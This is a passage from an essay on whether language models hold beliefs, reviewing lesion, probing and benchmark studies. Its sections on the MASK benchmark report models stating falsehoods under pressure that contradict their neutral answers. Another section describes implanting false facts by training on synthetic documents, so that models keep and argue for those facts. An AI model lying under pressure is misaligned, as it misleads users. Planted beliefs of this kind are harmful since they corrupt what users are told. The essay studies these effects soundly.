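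Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is a small set of connections that is enough to perform a task when the rest of the network is running on a misleading input. They studied ten tasks in five base models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five of the tasks tested formal competence, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. The other five tested functional competence, such as tracking which object is in which box or completing "France, whose capital," with "Paris".

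To measure how well a circuit does a task, they compared three scores:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the score of the intact model, m_0 is the score when the whole network runs on the misleading input, and m_C is the score when only the circuit gets the right input. Suppose the score measures how much more strongly the model predicts "Paris" than "Rome". It might be 6 for the intact model and −6 when the whole network processes "Italy" instead of "France". If the score is 4.2 when only the circuit processes "France", then F is 10.2 / 12, or 0.85. For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they could find that reached an F of 0.85. These circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections on average.

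They then compared the circuits by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, but it was only 0.15 between two formal tasks, so the low overlap does not by itself show a dissociation between the two kinds of task. The models seemed to have a collection of small, largely separate circuits, whereas in the human brain a single network responds to both grammar and word meaning. Much of what all the circuits shared was a set of feed-forward connections that ran through the whole depth of the network.

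The split was clearer when they tested circuits on each other's tasks. The median F was 0.11 between different formal tasks and 0.14 between different functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on the direction. When they grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. Even the higher scores are low, though. A typical grammar circuit recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another grammar task. The scores also measure what a circuit is sufficient for, whereas the dissociation test measures what the model can still do without the circuit. A circuit for agreement might not be sufficient to find the capital of France but still be necessary for finding it.

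Hanna and colleagues also tested the capital question in reverse, giving the city and asking for the country, and the result is more relevant to belief than their main one. The circuits for the two directions had an overlap of 0.43, far higher than most other pairs. For a representationalist, a belief should be one state with several uses, and someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France can normally use this to answer either question. We would expect this overlap if the model used the same stored information in both directions. However, the two tasks also have the same subject and almost the same form, so the shared connections may handle geography questions in general rather than any particular fact.

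### The closest thing to a double dissociation

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, carried out lesions much like those in the invented table. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks of four kinds: language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, physical reasoning, and social reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most, then disabled them by patching while the model did a different task. They scored the model by which of two continuations it gave a higher probability, so it didn't have to write a fluent answer.

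| Neurons disabled | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Loss of accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The separation also held in the other direction, since disabling the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning lowered performance on the language tasks by only 0.4% on average. Only the result for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Han and colleagues read the damaged models' output and found that lesions of the language neurons introduced grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning, while lesions of the physical reasoning neurons left well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

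The physical tasks mention objects and the social ones mention people, so the neurons might only reflect vocabulary. Han and colleagues tested this using GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of such words but couldn't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 had the division between language and everything else, but not the finer divisions between kinds of reasoning.

This is good evidence that much of a model's grammar depends on different neurons from its reasoning. It is less direct evidence about facts, because none of the tasks tested recall of a fact such as the capital of Spain. Some did need general knowledge, such as one in which the model had to judge that a hollow rubber duck dropped into a bath floats and that a heavy iron chain dropped into a swimming pool sinks. The language tasks were also quite similar, and three of the eight tested whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". This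 similarity may be why Han and colleagues found more shared mechanisms among language tasks than Hanna and colleagues did.

Patching would also have missed any neuron here that helps the model read about the duck and the chain alike. Han and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment on one model, setting neurons to zero instead of patching them. Zeroing the language neurons lowered performance by 8.5% on the other language tasks and 0.7% on the rest, so the pattern held. But it weakened with larger lesions. When they patched 5% of that model's neurons instead of 0.1%, performance fell by an average of 43% on tasks of the same kind and nearly 17% on tasks of other kinds.

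Han and colleagues also found that only the language neurons were present in substantial numbers in the early layers. They suggest that the network parses the problem first and that the reasoning systems then work on the result. If so, a large enough lesion to the parsing neurons should stop the reasoning too, even if the reasoning neurons are undamaged.

### Giving a model aphasia

Other researchers damage a model and check whether its output resembles the speech of people with aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that disabling particular components can reproduce recognised types of aphasia.

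Roll and colleagues scored people and language models on the same list of symptoms. They zeroed weights in five small models, collected 112,426 outputs and compared them with 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia. Every symptom appeared in the models' outputs, but at very different rates from the human samples. The meaning was unclear in 45% of the human samples and 14% of the models' outputs, and trouble finding words appeared in 22% and 0.3%. The models' outputs were much more likely to get stuck in repetition (43% against 11%). In a smaller set that speech therapists had labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classic type of aphasia, and none of the 255 samples from models did.

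Replacing weights with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results, so the difference isn't just a side effect of zeroing. However, most of the scoring was done by another language model, and Roll and colleagues treat its scores for individual symptoms with caution. They conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain is organised and don't result from damage to just any system that uses language.

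*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more determined attempt. The researchers trained a program to tell apart healthy speech, several types of aphasia, and the gibberish that broken models produce. Their targets were aphasia in general, Wernicke's aphasia, and Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and short of grammatical words. They asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They zeroed its attention heads, starting with those that, when zeroed alone, made the answer sound most like the target, until the program classified the answer as aphasic. They then restored every head they could without losing the effect.

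In seven older models the search reached its target in 38 of 42 settings, and in all 11 models it did so in 54 of 66. One lesion disabled 101 of the 1,600 attention heads in Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat, and the model's version of Cinderella became "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The program sometimes identified aphasia too broadly. It classed another model's answer about the sandwich, "You have to ask for it!", as Broca's aphasia, although the sentence is grammatical.

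When the same model was given separate lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the other, about three times as many as expected by chance. The lesions also did not reliably produce one type of aphasia. When models with a Broca or Wernicke lesion answered other prompts, only one of 184 answers showed the intended type, although most of the lesions damaged language in general.

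The researchers discarded any lesion after which a model answered "no" when asked whether it knew the story of Cinderella. The damaged Llama model's "yes" makes it resemble a patient who knows the story but can't tell it, but that answer was a condition for selecting the lesion, not a finding. The researchers' tests of knowledge are a better measure of what the model retained.

### Whether the facts survived

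The researchers gave the damaged models questions on global facts and high-school world history from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. They read off the probability each model assigned to the correct letter, so the models didn't have to write anything. Of the published experiments described here, this experiment comes closest to the dissociation test, because it damages a model's language and then checks its knowledge without relying on fluent answers.

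Much of the knowledge seemed to disappear. The median drop in the log-probability of the correct letter was 0.89, which is equivalent to a fall in probability from 0.70 to about 0.29. GPT-2 and the Pythia models, an older family of base models, had been close to guessing before any damage, so their results say little. The more capable models are more informative:

| Models | World history before the lesion | World history after the lesion |
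|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (two models) | 68% and 72% | 20% to 27% |
| Qwen3.5 (four models) | 65% to 91% | 21% to 53% |

Every lesion of the Llama models reduced their scores to roughly the 25% expected from guessing. The largest Qwen model held up best, falling from 91% to 53% after one of its lesions.

The models may have lost the ability to read the questions rather than the facts they needed to answer them, so this result doesn't establish that a model loses its knowledge when it loses its language, as someone who accepts Riley's argument might conclude. The models also did badly on simple tests of comprehension, such as whether babysitters watch babies. When the researchers restored the disabled heads' normal outputs while the model read the prompt, and disabled them only while it wrote, 53 of the 54 lesions no longer had their effect. This suggests that the lesions mainly impaired reading.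 Similarly, a person with severe Wernicke's aphasia would fail a written history exam, but that wouldn't show that she had forgotten the history.

The aphasia lesions removed attention heads, which move information between words, and left the feed-forward neurons intact. If those neurons store facts, the facts may have remained in the model even though information from the question could no longer reach them. The difference in lesions could also explain why Han and colleagues found so much more sparing. They disabled a very small share of the feed-forward neurons, while some of the aphasia lesions removed hundreds of heads.

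The researchers compared each damaged model with the intact one, but not with a model that had lost the same number of randomly chosen attention heads. They also disabled heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can itself disrupt a model. Some of the loss may therefore come from damage that was not specific to language or history.

Better controls would show only whether grammar and facts depended on the same parts of a model, not whether the facts were beliefs. Lesions could tell us more about belief if researchers aimed them at a single fact. Suppose one small lesion stopped a model from naming the capital of Spain, booking the hotel near the Spanish parliament, and detecting the error in "the Spanish government in Barcelona". A single state had then probably produced all three behaviors, which is much closer to what philosophers mean by a belief.

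### Damaging a model that can see

One way to avoid the reading problem is to use a model that accepts pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA, which combines a language model with an image-processing network. They added random noise to its weights instead of zeroing them, had it name the 175 pictures in a standard aphasia test, and compared its mistakes with those of 88 patients. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), lesioned models had matched the proportions of different errors in individual patients. The newer study tests whether people and models have trouble with the same pictures.

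Pictures that patients often named correctly tended to be ones that the damaged model also named correctly. The correlation was moderate, at 0.50, compared with 0.13 for the undamaged model. Six of the eight kinds of response that Yang and colleagues counted showed such a correlation, including correct answers and errors such as "dog" for a cat. The exceptions were words that only sound like the right one, such as "mat" for a cat, and invented words that resemble nothing. Yang and colleagues had predicted these exceptions because a model that produces written tokens has no stage at which it puts the sounds of a word together.

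A patient who calls a cat a "mat" has often recognised the cat and gone wrong only in producing the word. This is one of the clearest cases of knowing something without being able to say it, but the model and the patients differ on these errors. The model resembles the patients mostly in errors that arise while choosing a word by its meaning, where it is harder to tell whether the knowledge is intact.

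The test also couldn't show whether a model still recognised an object it failed to name. Clinicians can check this in a patient by asking them to match a picture of a fork to a plate or a hammer. Researchers could do something similar with a damaged model by comparing its internal response to the picture of the fork with its responses to pictures of the plate and the hammer.

### Taking away one language, or the words in between

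A milder lesion removes only one language. Someone who speaks English and Spanish could forget all her English and still know that Madrid is the capital of Spain. If a model could lose its English and still name the capital in Spanish, its knowledge of that fact couldn't depend entirely on its English.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a small core region of weights in language models whose removal harmed performance across many languages, and other regions whose removal mainly affected a single language. This suggests that a model uses some of the same weights for all its languages. But Hanna and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues zeroed the weights and didn't check whether the damage was confined to language. The core region might be necessary for everything the model does.

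In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some of the model's internal activity was the same in all three languages and corresponded to smallness and to the idea of an opposite, while other activity depended on the language of the question. By changing one part of this activity at a time, the researchers could make the model answer in another language or give a synonym instead of an opposite. So at least some of what the model represents isn't tied to the words of one language, though it could still depend on the model having a language at all.

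Researchers can also remove the words that a model writes while working something out, as Shibo Hao and colleagues did in 2024 with a method called Coconut. Ordinarily, a model that reasons in steps turns the result of each step into a token and takes that token as its next input. With Coconut, the network's final list of numbers goes straight back in instead. The model does this several times and then returns to ordinary text for its answer.

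On a logic task that required searching through many possible paths, a small model trained this way did better than one that wrote out its steps. This seems to be partly because a list of numbers can keep several possible next steps open at once, whereas a written word commits the model to one. Writing out the steps worked better on school mathematics problems. These results are evidence against the idea that a language model can only reason by producing words, though the model still needs words for the question and the answer.

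Hao and colleagues first trained the model on written solutions, then gradually replaced more of the written steps with silent ones. When they trained the model on silent steps from the beginning, it did much worse. This result fits Ivanova's comparison of language to scaffolding.

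## When a model's internal states and its answers disagree

When a model reasons without writing out its steps, researchers have no text to read, but they can still record every number the network computes. Some philosophers think evidence of belief should come from those numbers. An economist can test whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. They therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks claims as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They also object that models show very little behaviour to judge by, though this objection is weaker now that assistants run programs and make bookings.

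### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity. To build one for truth, they start with statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model and record the numbers that one of the later layers computes at the last word. They use the last word because information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the numbers at "Tripoli" can't reflect that the statement goes on to mention Libya.

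The probe receives these numbers and never the words. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into an output between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

Here the h's are the model's numbers, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and b = 0. If a true statement produces the numbers 2 and −1, the total is 2.5 and p is about 0.92. If a false one produces −1 and 1, the total is −1 and p is about 0.27. Training adjusts the probe's weights until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. It doesn't change the language model. The researchers then try the probe on new statements.

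If the probe does well, the model's activity carries information that correlates with truth, at least for statements like these, but the information may be about something else. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares the problem to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. The classifier may label a cow on sand as a camel. A successful probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

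### Early truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained truth probes on about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, and most did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model and at first got similar results, with 83% accuracy on scientific facts. But accuracy fell to 41%, worse than chance, when they tried negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training raised accuracy only to 53%. Whatever the probes detected correlated with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

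In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. If a model represents a statement as true, they reasoned, it should represent the negation as false. They gave the model pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trained the probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Here p₊ is the probe's output for the statement and p₋ its output for the negation. The first term penalises pairs of outputs that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, because it is 0.25 when both outputs are 0.5 but only 0.0001 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy that was often above 80% and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while writing that it was false.

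When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Most of the probes had learned to detect negation rather than truth. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, which satisfies the formula almost perfectly.

More varied training sentences might fix this particular mistake. But many other properties correlate with truth, such as being in textbooks or being widely believed. Researchers can label a statement confidently only if hardly anyone disputes it, so they cannot easily tell a probe for truth from a probe for common opinion.

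### Knowing more than the answers show

Instead of sorting unrelated statements into true and false, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared different answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a single question,

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

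An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, whereas an internal score can also use the network's intermediate computations. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe for the internal score. They say that the model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than every external score.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The scores below come from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

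| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Same, adjusted for length | Probability of "True" when checking it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
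| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. When the score is the model's probability of writing an answer, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K, the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, is 3/8. When the model instead judges whether each answer is true, K rises to 5/8. "Volvo Buses" then ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as correct. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

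Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma and two other models of similar size, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, about 1,700 questions. The questions asked who someone married, who made a product, who wrote a book or which label released a record. The probe beat every external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A 40% gap could mean an external K of 0.50 and an internal K of 0.70. For about 9% of the questions, a model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones.

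Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method, so asking differently can bring out some of what a model fails to write. By definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if an internal score beats every possible external score. Gekhman and colleagues tested only three external scores, so a better way of asking might narrow the gap further.

Hidden knowledge in this sense is also weaker than ordinary knowledge, because K depends only on the order of the answers. The probe's output is supposed to be the probability that an answer is correct, but it was below 0.5 for all six answers, even "Volvo Buses", and was 0.080 for "Volvo". Someone who had never heard of the bus could also have ranked the answers correctly by noticing that the question mentions Volvo. Gekhman and colleagues did not check related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital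 of France also has the information that Paris is in France.

### Answers without knowledge

Models also state things that they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, covers factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none:

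rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort had the highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had a rate of 55%.

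The rate measures something different from how much a model knows. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, while the very small LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%. But the rate does affect how much a reader should trust an answer as evidence. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and never give partial answers. If the first has a rate of 59%, it answers 177 of the other 300 questions wrongly, so about 80% of its answers are right. The second has a rate of 4% and gives 12 wrong answers, so about 98% of its answers are right.

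A wrong answer isn't always a guess, although Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess. Someone who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia isn't guessing when she says so, but the test would count her answer the same as a guess. If models have beliefs, some of their wrong answers may express false beliefs.

To tell falsehoods of this kind from lies, researchers need to know how the model would answer in other circumstances. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure to lie. One test claim is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers might first have the model write as the spokesperson of a politician who would like the rate to be lower. They then ask about the claim three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no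 claims they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers are consistent and the statement under pressure contradicts them, the researchers count that statement as a lie. If the model makes the same mistake in both settings, they count it as inaccurate but honest.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 such cases. Among the prominent models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but also tended to lie more. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its reply matched their classification in 83.6% of cases.

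It is less clear that all of these statements were lies. A lie requires an intention to mislead, and Ren and colleagues wrote that intention into the scenarios but didn't check whether the models had it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt in the benchmark, one of which requires the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that does so may be more like Robin reading from her worksheet than like a liar, even though Ren and colleagues excluded obvious role-play.

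The benchmark also treats a model's unpressured answers as its beliefs, so it can't show that those answers express beliefs. It does show that a model's answers under pressure are a poor guide to its answers without pressure. For the same reason, people usually give more weight to what someone tells a friend than to what she says in a job interview.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a model's internal state is enough like a belief to be called one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

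Accuracy means that the probe's output should mostly be right about things the model is in a position to know, because a model's true beliefs, if it has any, should help explain why it performs so well. The Madrid example satisfies this. The requirement doesn't apply to disputed claims, such as that humans have free will, because nobody can say which output would be right. Levinstein and Herrmann's versions of the Azaria and Mitchell probes did well, with 97% accuracy on capital cities.

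Coherence means that a probe's outputs should fit together. Its output for "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" should be low, and its output for "Spain's capital is Madrid" should be about 0.95 again. The probe should also work for combinations, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain and Proust was a French author". The early probes failed this requirement because they couldn't handle "not".

Uniformity means that a method for reading the model's internal state on one subject should also work on others. If the researcher needs to train a new probe to find out whether the model represents seven as larger than two, the state isn't uniform. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found that even affirmative and negated statements about cities seemed to need different probes. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity, and they admit that the criterion is partly for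 our convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but we would have trouble finding them.

Use means that the state should help determine what the model writes. To test this, researchers alter the state and see what changes, a more precise intervention than most of the lesions described earlier. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. In the Madrid example, the same kind of push should affect which city the model books a hotel in. However, a model's output depends on its goals as well as its beliefs, and true beliefs are just as useful to a model that is trying to deceive, so it isn't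 always obvious what should change.

Herrmann and Levinstein say little about whether a belief must last, because researchers had no good way to measure this at the time. Later experiments gave models new beliefs, or something like them, and tested whether these lasted when challenged.

### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: asserting the falsehood in the prompt, editing the weights that seemed to store the true fact, and training the model further on 40,000 documents that another language model had written as though the falsehood were true. They mixed these documents, which included news articles and textbook passages, with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't keep bringing up the subject.

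Slocum and colleagues first checked whether the models used the false facts without being asked about them. A model with the cake belief might have to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot its ovens run. Models that had been prompted or trained on documents usually passed these tests, while models with edited weights did badly.

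The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept the false fact and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it, while prompted models often gave it up. Longer reasoning made little difference to the trained models, one of which noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

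Training worked less well for less plausible facts. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Similarly, some people with Capgras delusion say their spouse is missing but never look for them. In both cases the evidence conflicts, and it may be more accurate to describe what the person or model does in each situation than to insist that they either believe the claim or don't.

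In the same study, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted facts. The probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the real ones as false, except when the implanted facts were the most absurd. The probes were therefore detecting something in the model, not just which statements are true in the world. That might still have been something like "what most sources say", because the model's training documents included textbooks.

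The probes gave much the same result for facts that the model had seen only in its prompt, although it often gave these up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models did not genuinely believe these facts, but that may be too quick. Someone who learns a fact from a leaflet and is then told that the leaflet is wrong can reasonably drop the belief, but she may well have held it until then. Keeping a false belief despite strong arguments is not a sign of good judgement either. The experiments measure how firmly a model holds something, and people hold some real beliefs quite loosely. Still, a probe that gives the same output for a firmly held fact and for one that the model will soon abandon misses much of what we want to know about a belief.

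A newer method falls between the two. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that match whatever facts are in its prompt, so that it learns to treat such facts as true. The trained model held new false facts more firmly than an ordinary prompted model, but still abandoned them when a user pushed back over several turns.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. The model may somehow register the falsehoods that the probes caught as false. However, the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that wording. As Slocum and colleagues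 point out, a model can represent two claims differently without disbelieving either.

### Information that a model does not use

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a woman who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong. When he predicts a rise, she predicts a fall, and her forecasts are very accurate. Her forecasts depend entirely on what he tells her, but they are not his beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe could extract correct answers from a model that never acts on them.

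On all three main theories, information in a model counts as a belief only if it would affect the model's behaviour in suitable circumstances. Those circumstances need not arise, just as someone may know the way to a hospital and never go there.

The hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* is a borderline case. Gemma's information about the bus had some effect when Gemma was checking answers, because "Volvo Buses" then scored as high as any other answer. But the clearest practical benefit came when the researchers used the probe to choose among 1,000 answers to each question, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The researchers benefited as the forecaster did from her uncle's tips, and this doesn't show that the models were using the information.

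Studying a model's internal states still relies partly on its words. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model had already answered correctly. They used the model's own correct answer as the example of a right answer, and a mistake it made when sampling more randomly as the example of a wrong one. This was reasonable, because a probe can learn to recognise knowledge only from cases where the model has it. But they took the model's correct answers as evidence that it had the knowledge, which is justified only if a model's words are some evidence of what it knows.

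This circularity doesn't necessarily invalidate probes. People could first trust thermometers because they agreed with touch in obvious cases, and then use them to correct touch in less obvious ones. A probe can likewise start from a model's words, provided that it later passes tests whose results those words didn't already determine. Gekhman and colleagues' probe passed such a test when it identified correct answers that the models had never written, but the early truth probes failed when tested on sentences containing "not".

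Picking out right answers shows that a probe is good at finding truths, but a model may also have false beliefs. A harder test would use an implanted falsehood. If a model had been taught that Spain's capital was Seville, researchers could alter the state that the probe reads and see whether the model changed its answer and also stopped booking hotels in Seville for trips to the capital. This test would still rely on the model's behaviour, but on much more of it than the answers used to train the probe. When a probe and an answer disagree, the more trustworthy is the one that better predicts what the model does next.

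## The case that behaviour is enough

If we can use a model's later behaviour to decide whether to trust a probe or an answer, perhaps we could judge by behaviour alone. We judge other people this way, and don't need to examine a friend's neurons to conclude that she thinks it will rain.

### The pen-pal argument

In 1992 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated what he took to be Turing's point with a pen-pal. If you had exchanged letters with someone for a lifetime, you would conclude that he had a mind even if you had never seen him. If a machine could write letters just as good, Harnad argued, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind just because it was a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues agree. They grant that meeting someone gives us more evidence, because we can see that she looks and moves as we do and can reason from our own case. But they doubt that having skin or a circulatory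 system matters, at least in principle, to whether someone has a mind.

The two cases differ because we already know that people who write letters have beliefs, and we don't know this about machines. Training on human writing might also explain why a machine writes good letters, whether or not it has a mind. Harnad's argument does rule out denying that something has beliefs simply because it is a machine.

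### The intentional stance

Harnad treats the letters as evidence of a mind. Some philosophers go further and hold that having beliefs just is behaving in the right way, or at least that behaving in the right way is enough. Much of this tradition comes from Daniel Dennett. We can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then working out what it should do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It is much quicker than calculating the voltages in the program's circuits or reading through its code.

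Interpretationism turns this method of prediction into a theory of belief. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use a definition on which a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald contrast people with apples. Gravity already predicts that an apple will fall, so saying that it wants to reach the ground adds nothing. With people, we have no other method that predicts behaviour nearly as well. The theory doesn't require consciousness or a separate internal state for each belief.

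Interpretationism also does not reduce beliefs to a figure of speech. A commenter on *the intentional stance llms edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Dennett criticised behaviourism and thought that beliefs and goals really exist.

Interpretationists like Dennett accept an attribution of beliefs and desires only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses this condition to answer the worry that the theory is too generous, since we could interpret a thermometer as believing that the room is at 20°C and wanting to tell us. The thermometer doesn't meet the condition, because we can explain it by the fact that mercury expands when it warms up, without mentioning beliefs.

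*AI Wellbeing* also distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is always sufficient for having beliefs, from versions that add conditions. These might require, for example, that nobody is controlling the system from outside, as a puppeteer controls a puppet. The paper concludes that all viable interpretationist theories, and all viable theories that define belief by dispositions to behave, imply that language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs and desires. Many of these theories imply the same about simpler systems that produce no language. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, takes such results as a reason to reject interpretationism, because he thinks it attributes mental states to machines that lack them.

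### Starting from simple observations

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a more sweeping conclusion without relying on interpretationism. They start from the claim that any user can observe ChatGPT understanding and answering questions, such as what the capital of France is. They then argue that a system that can answer questions and make suggestions must also have beliefs and desires. By following such connections, they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

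Cappelen and Dever reject the common sceptical reply that a language model is just autocomplete. They point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. They also object to treating a model's mistakes as evidence that it has no mind. Small children make things up and refuse to answer because an imaginary friend told them to, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Aliens with perfect memories would be just as wrong to conclude that we have no minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

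These replies are good, but they only remove objections. The positive case depends on the observation that ChatGPT understands the question, which is what a sceptic denies. Cappelen and Dever argue that people mean such descriptions literally, not loosely or as pretence. But drivers also say that the satnav thinks they are on the motorway, and few of them would insist that it has beliefs. A defender could answer that ChatGPT, unlike a satnav, can discuss its answer, correct it and use it to plan a holiday. That is a better argument, but it relies on the range of things ChatGPT can do rather than on how people describe a single exchange.

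Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, is more cautious. We usually converse for reasons. For example, we ask a question because we want to know something and believe the other person may know it. Frankish thinks that, even on a generous interpretation, language models have only a limited range of such desires and beliefs.

### Representations and dispositions to act

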